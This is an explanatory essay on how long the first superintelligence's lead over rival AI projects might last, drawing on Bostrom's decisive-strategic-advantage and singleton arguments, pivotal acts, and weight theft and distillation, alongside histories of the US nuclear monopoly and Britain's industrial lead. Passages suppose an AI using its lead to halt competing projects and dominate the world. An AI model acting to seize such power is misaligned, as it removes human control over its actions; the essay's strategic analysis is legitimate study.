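# How long the first superintelligence's lead over later AI projects would last

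## What a first-mover lead is and what could erode it

A first-mover lead is the advantage a project gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. In debates about advanced AI, that capability is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. If such a system is possible, some company or government will presumably build it first. People who have thought for years about how long that project would stay ahead give answers ranging from "a few months" to "forever".

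Suppose one project, the leader, builds a superintelligence that is aligned, meaning that its goals match what its developers, or humanity, intend. The system runs in a handful of data centers. A second project, the follower, is six months behind and has its own staff, chips and methods. The leader's success neither stops the follower nor makes the follower's system aligned. The lead might grow if the leader's AI improves itself and its tools so fast that nobody else gets close. It might also shrink to nothing as the follower's engineers learn the leader's methods, get a copy of its system, or work out the same things on their own.

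### Raw lead and catch-up time

One meaning of "six months behind" is the raw lead, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23, 2026 and scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing AI models. StanislavKrym, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that score on April 23. By this measure, the American raw lead in October was six months.

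The other is catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today. This could be longer than the six months the leader took to cover the same ground, because part of the follower's speed may come from the leader. The follower reads the leader's papers, copies its algorithms, and uses distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. When the leader halts, the follower can keep borrowing for a while, but it gradually runs out of things to borrow and has to finish with its own slower research.

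For this reason, the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), put the American raw lead over China at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, fitted an economic model to a six-month raw lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, and found that together they imply that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Because the twelve months are an input, the model does not independently confirm the forecasters' judgment, but it can be used to estimate catch-up times under other conditions. If the follower has as much compute (the chips, data centers and electricity for training and running AI) as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months in the model. Catch-up time can therefore be shorter than the raw lead, because compute keeps growing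 and a well-equipped follower has more of it at each stage than the leader had at the same stage.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

A project can be ahead of all others without being able to impose its will on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called that ability a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its superiority, in technology and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. That is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there.

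A large lead in AI may also give no strategic advantage if different owners control different copies of the AI. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject for an online reading group, that this could be true even if all the copies together were far more capable than the rest of humanity. Selling a technology usually divides control of it in this way.

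Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a more practical test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can, on its own, halt everyone else's development of technology stronger than its own while continuing its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Because the test requires will, a germ that kills 99 percent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but it would not give one to a democracy, which would never release it.

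If a leader uses its advantage to the full, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart. A singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security and otherwise letting people do as they like.

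### Bostrom's frontrunner argument

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that the first project would come to dominate. It starts from earlier technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and space, in which he found that the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Nothing suggests that AI projects would usually be closer together, so the first should have a similar lead.

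*Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's three speeds for takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. During takeoff, the system reaches what he calls the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

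Whether the first superintelligence is the only one for a time depends on how far behind the next project is compared with how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts a week and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes takeoff before the follower begins, and is then the world's only superintelligence. If takeoff lasts thirty years, a six-month lag hardly matters, and many projects go through takeoff at the same time.

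The moderate case is harder. Bostrom argued that even if both projects are taking off at once, the follower could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, because growth accelerates. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve three months apart. If capability grows tenfold every decade, the leader is about 6 percent more capable, but if it grows tenfold every month, the leader is a thousand times as capable.

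Bostrom concluded that one project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a singleton is likely to follow, unless there is extensive collaboration before takeoff. He added that a superintelligence with such an advantage would be more likely to use it than a group of humans would.

The argument drew immediate objections. The economist Robin Hanson, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* (2014), doubted that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everyone else combined. He argued that feedback effects, in which better software helps make better software, would also operate outside the project. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a city square, he wrote, but real industry took thousands of people and thousands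 of inventions. Hanson also guessed that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which is very hard to believe given the AI of 2026, but his question of why one project should gain so much more than others does not depend on that guess.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's summary that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. New technologies usually spread beyond their makers, and a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A project with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump. One reader, diegocaleiro, replied that the requirement was too strong, since a project that could overpower the world's main armies would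 not need to outproduce the world's economy.

The rise of language models has since mostly strengthened the critics' case. When Bostrom wrote, many people who worried about superintelligence imagined a program that would rewrite its own code within hours. Pimpale argues that systems of the present kind, which need long and expensive training, would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, and that several projects would probably be taking off together. That is the moderate case, where the argument is weakest and the outcome depends on how much leaks from the leader to the other projects.

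Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* defends a version of Bostrom's conclusion for this case. It first paraphrases the common view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects, technology passing between them through trade and theft, and coalitions forming against any frontrunner. Kokotajlo then sketches a toy model in which each project innovates at its own rate, either publishes its innovations or keeps them private, and can use everything public plus its own private stock. The project with the largest private stock then has the most innovations, even though the others together invent faster, and its lead over the second-best project grows with time. This offers an answer to Hanson, since the leader never has to out-invent the world, but the model assumes that private innovations stay private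 forever.

### What wears a lead away and what preserves it

Private innovations can reach rivals in several ways. Most obviously, algorithms spread when staff talk or change employers, when companies publish their research, and when rivals train models on the leader's outputs. A follower that learns a better training method this way doesn't have to discover it, but still needs the compute and time to train a model.

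A rival can catch up much faster by theft than by developing its own system. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take much or all of it overnight by stealing weights, copying algorithms or distilling American models (training its own on their outputs). Bostrom had assumed that even a rival that watched the leader closely would need months to change its approach. Larks, a reader of Grace's summary, asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another reader, DanielFilan, answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its hardware. These delays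 seem small next to the years it can take to develop a system from scratch.

Secrecy can't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) predicts that competitors will replicate advanced AI anyway, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The spread of hardware, the last eroding force, may also make independent discovery easier. Hanson observed that good software ideas are often available early but wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them. If that is right, falling chip prices bring the same breakthrough within reach of many projects at about the same time, and a modest company can later build what once took a national effort. In Gan's model, during a two-year pause in which neither side advances, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 solely because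 there are more chips, while the capability gap stays the same.

Three other forces could make a lead last. The leader may do faster research, because its better AI does more of the work and its greater compute lets it run more AI researchers and experiments at once. It may also build a larger economy. Parrack stresses that a country with far more chips can run far more AI workers even if its rival's models are just as good, so an advantage in quantity can outlast one in quality. However, a project that sells access to its AI to earn money for more chips also gives its rivals outputs to distill. If it hides its AI instead, it protects its secrets but, as Hanson noted, gives up the revenue.

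The third force is action to stop later projects. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to prevent others from catching up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "pivotal act" for one form of this, in which an aligned AI halts all competing and possibly unsafe projects. According to Pimpale, a treaty with strong penalties could have a similar effect without violence. To keep its lead through research and wealth, the leader has to outpace its followers year after year. Stopping them instead requires succeeding while it is still far enough ahead, and then keeping them stopped.

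### Why a temporary lead and a permanent one carry different risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin. A friendly first superintelligence removes this risk from AI only if nobody later builds an unfriendly one that can do irreparable harm. If its lead is temporary, each later project is another chance for that to happen. For illustration, if each later project independently had a 5 percent chance of producing such a system, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 40 percent after ten projects and about 64 percent after twenty.

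The real chance per project could change over time. The first system could use its months in front to strengthen computer security, prepare defenses against engineered diseases, or help later projects align their own systems. A later hostile AI would then face a better-prepared world. The value of a temporary lead depends on how much of this work can be done before the lead ends.

A permanent lead avoids a new gamble with each later superintelligence, but it makes everything depend on the first. Bostrom's list of a singleton's drawbacks starts with the risk that if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad, and there are no neighboring states to overtake it, shelter its refugees or show its people a better example. Someone who is sure that the first superintelligence is aligned has reason to want its lead to last, but the choice is harder for someone who is only fairly sure.

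A permanent lead may also not require the first superintelligence to be the only AI. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader called SteveG objected that no AI could be certain of remaining the only one, since another might survive quietly in some niche for thousands of years. Sebastian Hagen replied that it would only need to monitor the others and intervene when one came close to being a threat, so other intelligences could live as they pleased within limits on their power.

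## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 16, 1945, when it tested the first one in New Mexico, until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan. For those four years it seemed to have a decisive strategic advantage. Its economy had come through the Second World War undamaged, while the Soviet Union, its only plausible rival, had lost 26 or 27 million people and much of its industry. American officials tried to preserve the monopoly through secrecy and by buying up uranium, but never by force. They also proposed a treaty that would have ended it on their terms. Most of them expected the monopoly to last far longer than it did.

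### How long Americans expected it to last

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last, which range from two years to forever. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates in three months. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that a Soviet project working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20, probably 20.

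Physicists tended to give shorter estimates, since many of them knew the leading Soviet physicists and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five, which meant 1951. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted in 1954 that this had been a bad guess.

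The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts revised them. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the analysts predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they considered mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most likely. They circulated the same dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

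American analysts overestimated how long the monopoly would last mainly because they thought the Soviets lacked uranium. Groves had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and the CIA relied on prewar geological surveys that showed little good ore in Soviet territory. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year, and the only use for calcium that pure on such a scale was making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that the shipments could support as much as 60 tons of uranium a month, but they set the figure aside because it required more ore than they believed the Soviets had. Uranium is in fact fairly common, and people had thought it rare because hardly anyone had looked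 for it.

Groves was also sure that Soviet industry wasn't up to the job. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that Groves asked American industrialists about it in 1945, and an official of the chemical company DuPont replied that even with the exact blueprints the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviets would have needed a decade even if the United States had mailed them the complete plans on the day Japan surrendered. He was right about the obstacles, and Gordin agrees that problems with ore and industry slowed the Soviets most. But Groves missed that Stalin could put the bomb ahead of nearly everything else his ruined country needed.

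### What the Soviet project stole and what it had to build

The Soviet Union had its own nuclear physicists before it had any American secrets. A declassified study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, found that Soviet and American atomic work began at about the same time, according to Time magazine. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that two Soviet physicists calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction). The German invasion stopped their work. A secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin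 approved a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946 as part of the British team. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. He also warned them that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which they couldn't have measured because they had no plutonium. These stray fissions make a plutonium bomb fizzle if its parts come together too slowly, so the Americans used implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at once.

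Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Four known spies worked at Los Alamos during the war. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, ranks Fuchs far above the other three because he was a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory and understood how to enrich uranium.

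A bomb design is useless without fissile material, though, and making that material is most of the work (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). The Soviets had stolen some information about how to make it, but they had to work out most of the process themselves. In August 1945 they didn't know where their uranium would come from. A team sent to Germany had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in East Germany in 1946. By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

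The Soviet project suffered the usual delays despite its spying. Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947, but the date slipped repeatedly, and faults forced a long shutdown of the first plutonium production reactor. Fuchs had also helped develop the theory of gaseous diffusion, the best American method of enriching uranium, and had passed that on too, but the Soviets produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

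The highest estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union come from American officials of the period. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) put it at 18 months or more. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years, according to the 1950 news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Holloway's estimate, as summarized by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), is "months or even years". Wellerstein thinks any figure is hard to defend, because Soviet scientists distrusted the stolen material and redid all the work.

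If theft saved the Soviets 18 months, they would otherwise have tested a bomb in early 1951, about when Bethe and Seitz had expected, and the American monopoly would have lasted about five and a half years instead of four. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. The Soviet crash program took four, even though its leaders had the design and knew it would work, and Gordin notes that no country has ever beaten the American time. Copying saved the Soviets research, but they still had to build the mines, reactors and plants. Someone who stole a trained AI model could skip the equivalent of that construction too, given enough chips to run the model.

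### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and its power has no natural limit. In the design that worked best, radiation from the atomic bomb squeezes a separate package of fusion fuel until it ignites. Five countries reached this two-stage design.

| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
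|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2.2 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

In 1948 Fuchs also gave the Soviets an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, called the Super. It could not have worked, since with any attainable amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, it "would fizzle", according to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British theoretical physicist. The Soviets set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb and showed the stolen material to only one. Holloway says Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the other group, devised the "layer cake", which alternated fusion fuel with fissile material. The Soviets tested it in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. It was a real thermonuclear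 weapon, but the design limited its yield, and the United States had already tested a two-stage device of ten megatons.

Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich, from the group that had seen the stolen material, then arrived at the two-stage design. Holloway thinks they did not work it out from the fallout of American tests, as many people later suspected. Soviet scientists did analyze debris from the American tests in 1954, but they learned only that the explosions were thermonuclear. Just before their own test in 1955, the project's chiefs wrote to the Soviet leadership that they didn't know whether the Americans had come up with the same idea, though they thought it likely. This is good evidence that the Soviets invented the design independently, even if they were racing because the Americans were.

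The Soviets were three years behind on the hydrogen bomb, compared with four on the atomic bomb, although they had no working design to copy. By then they had reactors, a weapons laboratory and experienced physicists, which they had lacked in 1945. Theft seems to have mattered less in the long run than having a nuclear industry in place when the next idea came along.

The other three countries all knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they worked out much of the design themselves. In July 1954, under pressure from the American and Soviet tests, the British government decided to build one, and it succeeded before the United States resumed sharing weapons designs in 1958. China had Soviet help with its atomic program until the two countries fell out in the late 1950s, and then continued alone, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

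*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reports that China still needed only two years and two months to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, the shortest gap of the five countries. Its physicists had so little information that they searched foreign newspapers for details. France reached the atomic bomb four years before China but took almost four times as long over the next step, so a late start evidently didn't determine how fast a country went.

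Some Americans had wanted to stay out of this race. Oppenheimer expected the principles of nuclear weapons to spread whatever the United States did, and *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts how he opposed rapid development of the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950. Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would go ahead. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb of their own the previous summer, but Beria had not acted. Within weeks of Truman's announcement, Beria had decrees drafted and Stalin had signed them. That suggests American restraint might have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but probably not by much, since Soviet studies were already under way and Stalin wasn't inclined to leave such a weapon to others.

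### Could the monopoly have stopped a rival?

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. According to declassified counts, it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. They were atomic bombs of roughly the Nagasaki type, which took crews days to assemble. Holloway cites a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviets even with the thousand or so bombs it had in 1953. It also concluded that the five thousand or so of 1957, many of them thermonuclear, could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviets had hydrogen bombs too.

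Destroying the Soviet project would have taken much less force than winning a war, but the United States would have needed to know where the project was, and it had no agents inside the Soviet Union. When the CIA began dropping recruits in by air in 1949, the Soviets immediately arrested almost all of them and shot them. The bad forecasts also weakened the case for attacking early, since a president who expected the Soviets to need until 1953 to build a bomb had little reason to attack in 1948.

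In a memorandum of January 1946, Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. He had already acted on this reasoning on a small scale in 1945. He had American bombers destroy a uranium plant near Berlin that Soviet forces were about to capture, and US troops removed a thousand tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone.

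A few people outside the government went further. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The case for preventive war was that the chance to fight one safely would soon be gone. But the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe even if Soviet cities were destroyed. Many Americans also recoiled from killing huge numbers of people to prevent something that might never happen, and the country was bringing its soldiers home.

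The debate over preventive war became loudest after the Soviet test had ended the monopoly that the case for it mainly depended on. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. NSC 68, a policy review that the loss of the monopoly helped to prompt according to Burr (2009), had already rejected preventive war that April. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. By Pimpale's test, then, the United States never had a decisive advantage, because it was never willing to halt its rival and for most of the period was probably unable to.

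Threats short of war did little better. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb as political pressure. Stalin expected this and decided to look as tough as possible while his scientists worked on a Soviet bomb. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. In June 1948, when the Americans had about 50 bombs and he had none, he blockaded West Berlin. He correctly expected that the United States would not start a war, so its monopoly gave it little leverage over him.

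### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from the uranium mines onward, and would inspect every country. It would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

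The Soviet Union replied that countries should first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Neither government could comfortably accept the other's order. The American plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and halt their project while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would keep their know-how even if the deal collapsed. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone knew whether inspections worked. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

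Some historians and scientists have thought that an earlier and more open approach might have succeeded. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and to treat it as a common danger. Holloway says he sympathized with Bohr when he began his research but no longer did by the end. He thinks telling Stalin early might have made relations between the two countries less hostile, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. Washington and Moscow held no substantive discussions about the bomb from Hiroshima until the UN talks opened in June 1946.

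### Why so few countries followed

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed countries within a decade, which did not happen. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) counts about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons and only nine that have done so.

Part of the explanation is that making fissile material takes large plants and years of work, which slowed the Soviets too and is expensive and hard to hide. But 40 countries could manage it, so the main restraints must be political. One is the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which gives many countries much of the benefit of a bomb without the cost of building one. Another is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and the nuclear powers promised to help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager think this help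 was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without the bomb, though critics worry that it has also spread weapons technology.

Their own mathematical model suggests why a leader might offer such a bargain and a follower accept it. The leader shares some of its technology, and in return the follower gives up the dangerous part of the race. If the leader paid the follower to stay out instead, it would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. When the prize for winning is large, such a deal is possible in the model only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

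In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its atomic bombs and share peaceful nuclear technology once other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. Stalin preferred to build a bomb, which his scientists first tested three years later. About thirty countries could build one today but have chosen not to.

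## Britain's industrial lead and the countries that copied it

Britain was the first country to industrialize. In 1860 it still manufactured about three times as much per person as the United States and more than four times as much as Germany. Its industrial lead lasted for most of the nineteenth century, far longer than the American nuclear monopoly, which the Soviet Union ended in four years. Britain's rivals could buy its goods and hire away its workers, and for about 150 years British governments used laws to try to keep workers and machines in the country.

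### The bans on emigration and machine exports

Parliament built up the bans one trade at a time. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists acts from 1695 to 1786 for textiles alone. An act of 1718 made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. Acts of the 1770s and 1780s banned exports of textile and metalworking machinery, and then of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament extended the ban on enticement to coal miners.

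Notices in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that the penalties applied to the workers as well as their recruiters. According to another notice, the export bans covered models and plans as well as machines, and applied to ships' captains who knowingly took any of these aboard. Half of any fine went to whoever brought the case.

The bans were hard to enforce because skilled workers looked much like other passengers. Officials relied partly on oaths, which emigrants could break. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he had sworn falsely to leave England. He answered with a line of poetry to the effect that an oath belongs to the person who imposes it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

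Samuel Slater had worked his way up from apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed for New York posing as a farm worker, carrying the designs only in his memory. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought copies of Arkwright's machines but could not get them to work. Slater had machines running for him by the end of 1790.

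William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, left Britain in the 1790s for Russia and then Sweden. By 1799 he was building wool-spinning machines in Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John founded a works at Seraing, near Liège, that later made iron, steam engines and locomotives. The Cockerills could sell continental customers machines that British firms could not legally export.

Some governments also recruited deliberately. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, explains that these governments wanted British ironworking for cannon and British sailcloth for ships, as well as textile methods. France's best-known recruiter was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had supported a failed rising against the British king.

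In May 1824, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, a parliamentary committee reported on whether skilled workers should be free to leave and machines free to be exported. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year but kept the ban on exporting machines, with licenses for exceptions, until 1843. A mechanic could therefore legally go to France and build a machine that he could not legally send there from Britain without a license. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in "On the Exportation of Machinery", a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, that the policy sacrificed the firms that made machines to the firms that used them. Jeremy concludes that the bans became more contradictory over time and eventually impossible to enforce.

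### How long the lead lasted

The laws probably did little to preserve the lead, because it kept growing after Parliament repealed them. Britain's share of world manufacturing output peaked around 1880, almost forty years after the last ban ended. The table gives shares in percent, from Macmillan's textbook page *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
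|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

For 1913, Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* gives Britain 14.0 percent and Germany 17.7 percent, though these figures may come from a different series.

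According to a table from the University of Toronto, British industrial output doubled between the early 1870s and 1905 to 1909. But German output more than quadrupled, and American output grew more than fivefold.

Output per person measures the lead better than total output, because a large country can produce more in total while being less advanced. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which set Britain's level in 1900 at 100. The textbook calls the data far from perfect.

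| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Belgium | 9 | 10 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| Russia | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

By these figures, the United States in 1900 was at 69, a level Britain had passed around 1864, so Britain's raw lead was roughly 36 years. But at the pace of the next thirteen years, American industry needed only about seven years to reach Britain's 1900 level. If that pace did not depend on further British progress, those seven years were the catch-up time in 1900, about a fifth of the raw lead.

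In 1913, Germany was still about 35 years behind Britain in output per person, even though it produced more in total. Many more Germans than Britons still worked on farms. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts finds that, within industry, Germany had higher labor productivity than Britain by 1913.

### The advantages of backwardness

The best-known explanation for such fast catching up comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Fishlow (2003) traces it to a 1951 essay that became the opening chapter of Gerschenkron (1962), *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. The essay begins with Karl Marx's claim that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron called this a half-truth. Germany broadly followed England's path, but starting late can itself make a country develop differently.

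He argues that the further behind a country is, the more methods it can borrow that others have already invented and tested, so it can grow faster once it starts industrializing. It also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

A latecomer can also buy the newest equipment, since it has no old factories to protect. Gerschenkron thought expensive labor-saving machines were attractive even in poor countries with cheap labor, because few workers there were used to factory discipline. Latecomers therefore tended to build large modern plants, especially in heavy industry.

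Such plants need more money than a new firm can earn or borrow from its owner's relatives. British firms had grown largely on their own profits, but latecomers needed another source of capital. *Backwardness and the Role of Banking* (Good, 1973) summarizes the theory that moderately backward Germany relied on banks for capital and some of the business leadership that firms lacked. Russia was too backward even for that, so the state used its power to start industrial growth, and banks later took over directing capital.

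Many backward countries never caught up, so being behind was not enough to make a country grow quickly. In Bairoch's estimates, Russia rose only from 6 to 20 between 1750 and 1913, while China and India fell. The economist Agustín Bénétrix and his co-authors found that manufacturing per person tended to grow faster in less industrialized countries, but only between 1920 and 1990. The tendency was strongest from 1950 to 1973, when many of these countries were restricting imports to make goods at home.

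Gerschenkron described only what happens in a backward country once industrialization gets under way, and he drew on countries where it had. His account doesn't explain why it started in Germany decades before it started in most of the world. Part of the answer must be what a country already has, including a government or banks able to make up for the conditions for industrialization that the country lacks, and people who can use borrowed technology.

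### What it costs to copy a product

Until around 1980, economists often assumed, without measuring, that imitation was cheap. For *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, choosing both firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what copying would take.

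The study covered only legal copying. It counted every cost of bringing the imitation to market, including research, pilot plants, equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and any work needed to get around a patent. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that copying a product cost on average about 65 percent as much as innovating and took about 70 percent as long. At that rate, an imitator that started on release day would take about 2.8 years to copy a product that took four years to develop. But for about half the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovating.

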